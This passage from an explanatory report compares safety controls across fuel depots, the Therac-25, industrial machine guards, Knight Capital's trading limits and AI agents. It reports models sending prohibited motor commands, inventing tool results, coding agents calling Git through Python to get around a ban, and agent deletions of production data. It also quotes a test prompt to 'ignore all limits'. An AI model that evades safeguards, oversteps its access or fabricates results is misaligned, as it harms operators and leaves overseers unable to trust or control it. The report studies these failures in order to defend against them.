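The nominally independent gauge and switch measured the level in different ways, and on the night they failed for different technical reasons. But the same contractor looked after both, and the same weak system for recording faults hid the condition of each. The Competent Authority found that the failings of one increased dependence on the other and that management never examined the two together.

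A layer of protection analysis with standard figures would have been badly wrong for this tank. The gauge failed fourteen times in just over three months, a rate of about 50 a year, compared with 0.1 a year in the example above. Most of these failures didn't threaten an overflow, because someone noticed the fault or the tank wasn't close to full. But once the gauge had stuck during filling, its alarms were certain to fail, and the switch was also certain to fail with the lever down.

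Other safeguards were missing or weak. The supervisors' screen had an emergency stop button that nobody had connected to the valves, and some supervisors didn't know this. The supervisors had no direct control over the pipeline filling the tank, and they didn't know that its flow had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The concrete walls around the tanks, which should have contained a spill, leaked at the joints and where pipes passed through them.

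Several changes that led to this situation had received too little attention. The site was handling four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring terminal had closed in 2002, and the increase put the supervisors under pressure. When the depot replaced the switch in 2004, nobody assessed what the new design would require of the people who tested it. Before that, Tank 912 had stayed in use for about three months with a switch that staff knew was broken.

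The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* prioritized keeping fuel inside the tanks and called for high-integrity systems to do so. The Competent Authority also repeated a lesson from the Texas City refinery explosion, nine months before Buncefield, that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring and shouldn't rely on an operator responding to an alarm.

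Courts convicted five companies, including TAV, which made the switch, and the maintenance contractor, and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The company legally responsible for the site had a board but no employees, and the court found that it had failed to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from moving below horizontal and disabling the switch when the padlock is missing.

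## Interlocks on machines and laboratory instruments

An interlock makes a dangerous action impossible while a stated condition holds, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. The Buncefield depot had an independent safety switch that didn't work, whereas the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, was built without several independent interlocks because its manufacturer had decided to rely on software.

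Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' files and other documents.

### A strong beam and a turntable

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the beam had about 100 times the current. It struck a target, which produced the X-rays, and a filter then evened them out and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. The greatest danger was that the strong beam would reach the patient without the target and filter in the way.

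Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose not to duplicate all of those interlocks. In the Therac-25, the same software positioned the turntable and checked its position.

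AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It gave a probability of $10^{-11}$ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without explaining the figure. Multiplying failure probabilities, as process engineers do, cannot produce a meaningful result if the calculation leaves out the component that provides most of the protection.

### An overdose, step by step

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to give a patient 180 rads of electrons. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip, and quickly corrected it. Leveson and Turner explain what the software did, based on AECL's description:

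1. The program treated the form as complete before the correction and set the beam for X-rays.
2. It began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator changed the mode to electrons during those seconds. The program was supposed to watch for such changes, but because of a bug it stopped watching after the first of several short delays.
4. Another part of the program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
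5. Nothing compared the beam's settings with the turntable's position. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

The machine soon stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause, and this turned the beam on again. The operator could not see or hear that the patient was in pain and trying to get up, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

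Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who also died.

Operators had learned to treat the machine's error messages as a nuisance. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose warnings on some days. Operators could restart by pressing one key. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, instead recommends making actions that can lead to an unsafe state hard to perform.

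The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. People had used these machines for thousands of hours without triggering the fault, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it.

### The same bug on an older machine

The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week and then not again for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the form were triggering the bug.

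The bug put no patient at risk, because the Therac-20 had circuits that monitored how the electron beam was spread. If the software set the machine up wrongly, these circuits kept the beam from turning on. They did not depend on the software, so the bug could not disable them.

The interlock also hid the bug. The blown fuses were evidence of a software fault, but for years people saw them only as an inconvenience. When AECL reused software from the Therac-20, it copied the bug into a machine without those circuits. A record of the actions an interlock blocks can therefore reveal a dangerous fault, but only if someone investigates why the interlock keeps triggering.

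### Why one bug is not the explanation

Leveson and Turner argue that fixing individual bugs is a poor way to make a machine like the Therac-25 safe, because complex software will always have another bug. For example, in January 1987, a different bug in the Therac-25 caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on each pass, but the counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

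Organisational failures also contributed. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It improved the switch and told hospitals that safety had increased by "at least five orders of magnitude". When staff in Yakima suspected an overdose that winter, this claim helped persuade them that the machine could not have caused it. AECL also told them that it knew of no similar injuries.

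A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position in September 1985, and a Canadian regulator requested one that November. AECL had not installed it when the Tyler accidents happened. The sensor would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but perhaps not the two in Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator had asked for but the beam was wrong.

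The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually required a hardware interlock on the turntable. Leveson and Turner also describe a new circuit that measured the radiation and shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. It covered far more faults than the turntable interlock because it detected dangerous radiation whatever its cause. An FDA official later wrote that other software errors might remain, but the added safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

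Leveson wrote in 2017 that manufacturers in many industries were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and that similar radiation accidents had continued. Leveson also rejects assigning probabilities to software flaws, and points instead to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or testing. The Navy had lost no submarine in the programme in 54 years, after losing one about every three years before it. Other improvements over those decades may have contributed to this.

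### Workers who defeat guards

An interlock protects people only while it is connected. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, a study for Germany's industrial accident insurers, whose umbrella organisation is now called DGUV, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) investigated how often workers in German metalworking companies disable safeguards.

In 2004, the researchers collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and workplace safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were bypassed permanently or temporarily. Safety specialists employed by companies estimated just under a third. Later publications often present the 37% as a measured share. For example, KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) describes the study as having "shown" this figure, although nobody had counted bypassed devices on a random sample of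 machines.

Respondents most often cited time as the reason people bypass safeguards. Saving time, pressure to perform and higher output together made up 43% of the reasons given.

Inspectors also completed detailed forms on 202 cases of bypassing that they had discovered or that employees had told them about. These cases probably overrepresent bypasses that are easy to see. They nevertheless show how ordinary the practice was:

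- Disabling the safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of cases required no special tool or key.
- Where workers had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, they left it disabled during automatic operation in 69% of cases.
- The manufacturer's own service staff had shown people how to bypass the safeguard in 19 cases.
- Accidents or near misses had occurred on about 20% of the machines, although the bypass was not necessarily the only cause.

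Operators rated the danger from the bypass at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. The researchers suggest that operators come to see a bypass as harmless because usually nothing happens. But on 30–40% of the machines where workers had bypassed a safeguard for automatic operation or setup, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey that covered more industries. Its 839 participants, surveyed between 2020 and 2022, estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines. This does not establish a decline from 37%, because the first survey was about protective devices and the second was about machines. In wood and metal companies, the estimate was 39.6% of machines.

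Respondents reported more bypassing where a manager had known about it (33% of machines) than where no manager had (22.9%). Accidents caused by bypassing were also about twice as common where a manager had known. Managers' tolerance may encourage bypassing, but managers are also more likely to know about it where it is common.

### Removing the reason for a bypass

A designer can make an interlock harder to defeat or give workers less reason to defeat it. European rules at the time of the first survey concentrated on making interlocks harder to defeat. They required that nobody could easily defeat one by hand or with a readily available object, such as a coin, a screw or a piece of sheet metal.

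The international standard for interlocks on guards, ISO 14119, covers both approaches. ISO (2024) describes the current edition as guidance on choosing interlocks and minimising foreseeable ways to defeat them. The draft that ISO (2021) circulated before this edition has a clause called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat interlocking devices", which also lists measures that make defeat harder, including controls on copying keys.

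Suppose a worker needs to see exactly where a lathe's tool touches the metal, but the window gives a poor view and the lathe stops whenever its door opens. The worker can do the job only by disabling the door switch. The manufacturer could add a setting-up mode in which the lathe turns slowly with the door open, but only while the worker holds down a button. The worker would then not need to disable the switch, and opening the door would still stop the lathe when it is running at full speed.

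Industrial robots, which have their own safety standard (ISO 10218, revised in 2025), commonly offer a similar mode for teaching the arm a new position. The arm moves slowly, and only while the person beside it holds a switch in its middle position. It stops if the person lets go, or if they squeeze harder, as a frightened person might.

The later German survey fits the idea that inconvenience drives bypassing. Workers most often defeated safeguards while finding and clearing faults, according to 63% of respondents. About 45% said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors, but only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which interfere less with the work. Neither survey tested whether machines built to the newer standards are bypassed less.

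Developers who turn off approval prompts to work faster have a similar motive. A safe mode for a common task might keep the protection in use better than a stricter rule against turning it off.

### APEXA: motor limits outside the model

Language-model agents now operate some laboratory instruments. The Advanced Photon Source, at Argonne National Laboratory, produces intense X-rays that scientists use to study materials. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent there that mainly analyses data but can also move an instrument's motors. A wrong move could waste scarce time on the X-ray beam or damage equipment.

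The agent sends its motor commands to a server, which runs five checks in ordinary code before passing anything to the control system:

- Is the requested position within the permitted range?
- Has the motor reached a limit switch, a sensor at the end of its travel?
- Is the move longer than half the motor's full range?
- Is the speed permitted?
- Would a continuous movement last too long?

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the server should refuse the command. In one, the agent receives a prompt to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They ran each scenario on a simulated motor controller with four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and smaller GPT-5-mini. With the checks on, no unsafe command got through in 200 trials. When the rules were only in the prompt, 15 got through. Nine of those were moves longer than half the motor's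 range, and four were to positions outside the permitted range.

The result of 0 in 200 means that no dangerous commands passed checks written to stop those kinds of command. Tripathi and colleagues say that this result holds "by construction", and anyone can reproduce it without running a language model. Testing four models therefore adds little evidence about the checks. The test confirms that the code works on 50 prepared cases, but it can't be used to estimate how often the code would fail on new ones.

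Every scenario called for a refusal, so a server that rejected all commands would also have scored 0 in 200. The test does not show how often the checks block useful moves, which matters because scientists who find the limits too strict may want to remove them. The test also used no physical motor. A real limit switch can stick, and a real motor's position can differ from the one recorded in the software.

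The five checks may also miss some dangerous moves. As described, each check examines one motor's movement, so two motors could both stay within their limits and still push a detector into a sample holder. The scenarios include rapid movements of several motors, but Tripathi and colleagues do not explain which check stops them.

The prompt-only result shows that these models sometimes sent commands that their written instructions prohibited, though each scenario was run only once. It doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the scenarios were designed to provoke it.

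APEXA also checks whether the agent's analyses took place. Models had sometimes produced a complete comparison of two calibrations, including file sizes, when no command had run. If a response contains the text of a tool call but no tool has run, APEXA now withholds the answer and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, it reports that nothing was executed. This prevents some invented results, but a tool that runs can still produce incorrect results.

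### Other routes to the same instrument

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), published in September by staff at the Advanced Photon Source, gives broader advice. It recommends treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Limits on movement, speed and exposure should be in the instrument's firmware or control system where possible, and otherwise in ordinary code between the agent and the instrument. Requests outside the limits should fail closed. The facility's existing machine protection keeps final authority, and a human operator can override the agent at any time. The Therac-20 had a similar arrangement, in which the computer operated the machine but separate circuits could prevent the beam from turning on.

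Du and colleagues also discuss the danger of two programs sending permitted commands to the same instrument at the same time, which limits on individual commands don't prevent. For example, an agent might move a motor while a scientist's scan is measuring a sample. The usual protection is a lock, which lets only one program control the instrument at a time.

BAIT MCP, a tool server used at the facility, implements such a lock by sending an agent's requests to a queue server that can carry out only one operation at a time. During a scan, the agent can read a motor's position, but the queue server rejects any request to move the motor, so the agent does not have to remember that a scan is running.

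This lock covers only commands that go through the queue server. It cannot detect a scientist moving the motor by hand or another program sending commands directly to the control system. APEXA's five checks likewise protect a motor only from commands that pass through their own server. An agent that can write and run its own code might bypass these servers, as coding agents have reportedly got around a ban on the `git` command by calling Git from Python.

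Du and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing the lock at whichever point shared by all users and programs is closest to the hardware. The lock should record who holds it and expire safely if the program holding it crashes. They also suggest a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway would let the agent read values but not change them, and staff would allow changes only to the settings a task needs. The same restriction would apply to a new script or a different harness on that computer.

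A command can also run without human approval if each program relies on another to require it. BAIT MCP moves hardware as soon as it receives a valid command, because its designers expect the harness to prompt a person for confirmation. If a team connects a harness that has no such prompt, the agent can move the instrument without anyone reviewing the command.

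## Risk limits in electronic trading

The stockbroker Knight Capital checked customers' orders before they reached its router, the software that sent them to US exchanges, but hardly checked what the router sent out. On 1 August 2012, the router sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Like the laboratory tool server that left confirmation to the harness, the router relied on checks elsewhere in the system.

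The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in the 2013 order that settled its case against Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### An old function on the eighth server

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues.

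SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counting step to an earlier point in SMARS, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg after the change.

In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an older function, and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

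Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each one, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

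In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 for each customer order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

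Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Returning to the previous version is often a safe response to a bad release, but here that version contained the fault. Customers' orders still carried the flag that triggered it, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

### The controls Knight lacked

Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code, but the SMARS team had none. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. A script that compared the code on the eight servers would also have found the difference.

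Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, Knight's own systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did read one would still have needed to know why a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was active.

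Knight Capital did not compare the orders leaving SMARS, its order router, with the orders entering it. Such a check would have detected thousands of trades for one customer order. Knight did limit order prices to within 9.5% of the best available price, but the limit did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened. All 212 of the orders that triggered the fault were in this group. The limit also could not stop large numbers of orders at ordinary prices.

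Knight had no automatic limit on its total exposure, the amount of money it had at risk. The unwanted trades collected in an internal account with a position limit of $2 million, but exceeding this limit did not block new orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that the positions were growing. The screen showed trades only after they had happened, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

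Finally, Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team searched for the cause while SMARS continued to trade. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that stopped automatically when they reached a set limit on profit or loss, but the router had no such shutdown.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

Most investors cannot send orders directly to an exchange and have to go through a broker, so the broker's systems are the last place to stop a bad order before it trades. The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar private venue, including those that let customers use their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010).

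A broker with market access must have controls reasonably designed to do the following:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- block orders with a clearly mistaken price or size, and orders that look like accidental duplicates
- ensure that its trading complies with other regulations

The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

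These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Otherwise, a hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection could raise its own limit whenever the limit blocked a trade. SEC staff allow a narrow exception. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may assign certain regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, if the client is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for itself.

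### One order, two limits

Suppose a broker lets a customer buy up to $1 million of shares a day. The customer has already bought $700,000 of shares and has another $150,000 in open orders, which the broker has sent but have not yet traded. The customer now asks to buy 2,000 shares at up to $52 each.

The credit check adds the completed purchases $E$, the open orders $O$ and the largest possible cost of the new order, which is the number of shares $q$ times the highest acceptable price $p$. The total must not exceed the limit $L$:

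$$E + O + qp \le L$$

Here the total is $700{,}000 + 150{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times 52 = 954{,}000$ dollars, so the order passes. The price check then compares the customer's price with the best offer, the lowest price at which anyone will currently sell. If the best offer is $50 and the broker allows purchases up to 5% above it, the highest permitted price is $52.50. The order passes this check too, and the broker sends it to an exchange.

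Each check catches errors that the other misses. If the customer types 20,000 shares instead of 2,000, the price is still normal, but the total rises to $1.89 million and the credit check rejects the order. An order for 200 shares at $520 would cost the same $104,000 as the original and pass the credit check, but the price check would reject it.

The credit check can also stop a program that repeats an order by mistake. A second copy of the original order would bring the total to $1.058 million, which is over the limit. This works only if the broker counts open orders as well as completed purchases. Otherwise, a fast program could send thousands of copies before the first one traded, and every copy would pass. Knight's limits for its trading groups had this flaw.

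Repeated orders can also get past a price check. If each purchase raises the price by 0.1%, a hundred purchases raise it by about 10.5%, even though each order was close to the current price when it was placed. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, recommends that brokers splitting up a large order compare later pieces with the price at the time of the first piece, which reveals their combined effect on the price.

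A lower limit reduces the losses from a malfunction but can block legitimate orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so a firm-wide limit of $1 billion would have stopped the router after about seven minutes. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost roughly $70 million instead of $460 million. A limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of perhaps $7 million. But a broker that handles a tenth of the country's share trading may hold large positions on an ordinary busy day, and a low limit would then block its customers' orders.

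### Compliance reviews that missed the gaps

The Market Access Rule already applied to Knight when the router failed. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, except with certain requirements that the SEC postponed until 30 November that year.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the first deadline and concluded that they met the rule. The review mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, so it could not detect missing ones. Knight did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, or notice that the monitoring screen could not block an order.

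Knight's written description of its controls was also incomplete. It omitted one trading desk until July 2012, even though that desk had made erroneous trades in earlier months. Staff conducting later reviews spent much of their time correcting the description before they could evaluate anything. They also disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to judge a control or only to confirm that it existed.

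In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule requires certifying that the controls themselves comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the controls were adequate. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements with much the same mistake. Correct wording would not have stopped any orders, but the certificate was meant to make the chief executive responsible for checking that the controls worked.

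Knight also had a warning from an error in another system in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to generate prices. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for different reasons. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 responded to early overdoses in a similarly narrow way, by improving one switch.

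Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The firm also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss on the trades. The firm therefore already had a much stronger financial reason than the fine to want working limits, but it was unaware that its limits did not work.

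Other brokers have continued to make some of the same mistakes. In December 2025, FINRA reported finding firms that set limits at unreasonable levels and firms that excluded certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight's price limit excluded orders for the opening auction. Some firms let an exchange or other venue set their limits, so they did not have direct and exclusive control over those limits. FINRA does not say how many firms had each problem.

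FINRA also describes how firms handle exceptions. A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block holds it until an employee decides whether to release it. FINRA recommends that the employee record the reason and that a supervisor review these decisions separately. Firms can also raise a customer's limit for part of a day, but some did so without requiring approval or making sure that the old limit was restored. If nobody reverses the increase, the control stays weaker, as it does when a process plant leaves a safety bypass in place.

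### Trading halts and kill switches

Exchanges provide a second layer of protection, largely independent of the broker's own software and staff.

US exchanges stop all share trading if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls far enough in a day. Under thresholds that took effect in 2013, falls of 7% and 13% from the previous day's close each normally stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A separate system, called limit up-limit down, prevents trades in an individual stock outside a band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for at least five minutes.

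Earlier versions of these halts existed in August 2012, but even the current ones would have given Knight little protection. Its router was pushing some stocks up and others down, so the index would not have fallen by 7%. A pause in one stock would have left the router trading in the other 153. Halts protect the market as a whole by limiting how far and how fast prices move, but they don't limit how many shares one broker buys.

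A kill switch cancels the open orders of one firm, or of one of its systems, and blocks new ones. Many exchanges offer kill switches to the brokers that trade on them, and European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately.

A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, so a firm that uses it late still has to sell or buy back whatever it has accumulated. Disconnecting all of Knight's systems would also have cut off customers who accounted for about a tenth of US share trading. Disconnecting only its router, SMARS, which handled about 1% or a little more, would have caused much less disruption. Staff are more likely to use a switch early if it stops only the faulty system and if someone has decided beforehand what justifies using it.

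A deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which would have left no time for a person to reach such a switch. At Knight, a switch could have prevented much of the loss even if staff had needed several minutes to decide to use it.

### AI agents with access to trading

FINRA's rules apply to AI in the same way as to other technology. In a December 2025 report, FINRA warned that AI agents may act beyond the authority their users intended to give them, and suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents, record their actions and restrict what they can do. A FINRA blog post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists agents that execute trades with "varying levels of human oversight" as one type of AI agent.

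FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, was more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), the report suggests giving agents narrow access to a firm's systems and no access to those that trade, make payments or change customers' accounts. It also recommends detailed logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. The report does not create new rules, but its suggestions rely more on limiting what an agent can access than on instructing it to behave well.

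Some brokerage customers already use agents to trade. The online broker Robinhood lets a customer's agent place orders only in a separate account, funded with money the customer has set aside for it, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). The separate account works like a narrow credential, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions cannot trade with the customer's main savings. Under Robinhood's disclosures, the customer is ultimately responsible for the agent's trades.

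In June 2026, US Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended protections for this kind of trading, such as limits on order size or approval before a trade. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's legal duties.

The Market Access Rule covers orders that customers send through a broker's connection, and its basic requirements are the same whether a person or a program chose the trade. The broker's credit and price checks should therefore apply to an agent's orders too. But if the customer can afford the order and the price is normal, these checks can't detect that the order is for a stock the customer did not want.

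Foster and Sherman raise a further problem that limits on individual accounts cannot solve. If many agents use similar models and react to news in the same way, they may all sell at once. Prices could then collapse even if every order is within its customer's limits. No single broker would necessarily see the whole pattern, so stopping the fall would depend on the exchanges' trading halts.

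## Where controls on coding agents and on other automated systems agree and differ

An exchange can halt trading in a falling market without any broker's cooperation because it controls the trading system. Most limits on coding agents are less independent of the agents they limit, and many depend on settings that the agent's users can change. The table compares the eight cases on this and related points.

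| Case | Where the limit sits | Independence from what it limits | Who can bypass it | Known failure rate | Can people undo the damage? | Who has a specific legal duty to maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Text the model reads | None, because the model interprets its own rules | The agent, by ignoring or editing the file | For some rules, with widely varying results | The file doesn't help with this | Nobody |
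| GitHub's cloud agent | Hosting service | High for branch rules, lower for AI reviews | Administrators | No | Usually for code, not for actions through outside tools | Nobody |
| Sandboxes and approvals | Operating system and harness | High for sandboxes, partial for approving models | The developer | Small samples for approving models | Only from copies the agent can't reach | Nobody |
| Access to production (Replit, Amazon, PocketOS) | Database, cloud role or provider's API | High, unless the agent finds a broader credential | Whoever grants access | No | Yes in these cases, after some disruption | Nobody |
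| Code review | Before the merge | Partial, because reviewers read the agent's explanation | Administrators, and agents using their accounts | Partly, from collections of old bugs | Usually, until deployment | Nobody |
| Process plants | Separate sensor, logic solver and valve | High, though shared causes weaken it | Authorised staff | Estimated from tests and maintenance records | Not after an explosion | The site's operator |
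| Machines and instruments | Guard, circuit or control server | High for hardware, lower for software | Workers, often within minutes | Standards set design targets, but the surveys only estimate bypassing | Not after an injury | Manufacturers and employers, for machines |
| Electronic trading | Broker's systems and the exchange | Partial for the broker's limits, high for trading halts | The broker's authorised staff | No | Rarely, because completed trades stand | The broker |

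"Nobody" in the last column means that no law specifically addresses the control. Contracts and general laws, such as those on personal data, may still make a company liable for what its agent destroys.

### Independence, bypass and recovery

The clearest successes were controls that did not depend on the part that failed. The Therac-20's circuits blocked a dangerous beam regardless of what the software had done, and a database server can likewise refuse a delete command from a model that has misunderstood something. The people and accounts that maintain a control also have to be independent of the part it guards against. At Buncefield, one contractor looked after both the gauge and the backup switch. At Bashi AI, agent sessions used an account that could approve changes and lower the number of approvals required.

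People can switch off any of the controls in the table, and they usually do so for speed. Process plants, unusually, have a standard that governs bypasses, including how each one will end. No comparable standard applies to a developer who gives Codex full access or an administrator who exempts an agent from a ruleset. Software teams could copy the practice with little effort by giving every exemption an owner and an end date.

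Standards for process plants and machinery turn failure rates into design targets, though at Buncefield standard figures would have been badly wrong. Most of the figures for software safeguards come from prepared test cases or small samples, such as the 52 overeager actions on which Anthropic tested its automatic approver. They help a company compare two versions of a safeguard, but they don't show how often either will fail in everyday use.

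Software companies can rely on recovery far more than industrial plants can, because a database is easy to copy, while an exploded fuel depot or an irradiated patient can't be restored from a backup. This advantage depends on keeping the backups out of the agent's reach. Even perfect backups can't undo some kinds of harm, including leaked customer data, a stolen key or a payment to the wrong person. Strict gates are most valuable for actions that could cause such harm and for deleting backups.

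### Enforcing safety outside the model

Fokou argues that the system that reasons about actions must be unable to carry them out. In Fokou's design, Parallax, the model can only propose an action to a separate process, where a validator decides whether the action runs. Parallax treats the model as fully untrusted, however well its developers trained it. It also labels sensitive data so the validator can detect when the contents of a password file are about to leave the computer. Before a destructive action, it saves the current state so the user can restore it.

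On its normal setting, the validator missed three of 280 attacks and blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, though the true rate of wrongly blocked actions could be as high as about 6%. A stricter setting stopped all 280 attacks but also blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fokou had added rules after earlier tests revealed gaps, for example in the protection of files that hold credentials, so new attacks might succeed more often than these did.

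In preliminary runs, Fokou also tried the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. All three refused every harmful request, with or without the validator. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files in a brief test. Fokou therefore presents the validator as insurance for cases where a model's training fails. The evidence supports that description but does not show how often users would need the validator.

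"Outside the model" here means outside the agent's own model, since the validator also uses models. Fixed policy rules stopped only 43 of the 280 attacks. A stage that combines a trained classifier with fixed patterns stopped 163, a language model stopped 73, and the one remaining attack went to a simulated human. Madatha would object to this arrangement on the principle that one non-deterministic component cannot be a trustworthy control for another.

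The process industry is less strict and counts an operator's response to an independent alarm as a layer of protection, although people are unpredictable too. By that standard, a second model can be a useful layer if it fails for different reasons than the first. Each pair would need to be tested for this, because models with similar training may miss the same errors.

Parallax's validator checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. This gap matters especially for coding agents, which constantly write and run scripts. A faulty cleanup script deleted the 48,000 files in the options project.

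### How many rules fixed checks can cover

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied checks written in ordinary code, which they call symbolic guardrails. They examined the written policies for three test agents, which were an airline booking agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. The policies contained 126 safety and security requirements on the agents, and these checks could enforce 93 of them (74%).

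| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline booking | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 requirements. For example, before the airline's software cancels a ticket, it can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked. The other five needed a check that tracks earlier steps or where information goes.

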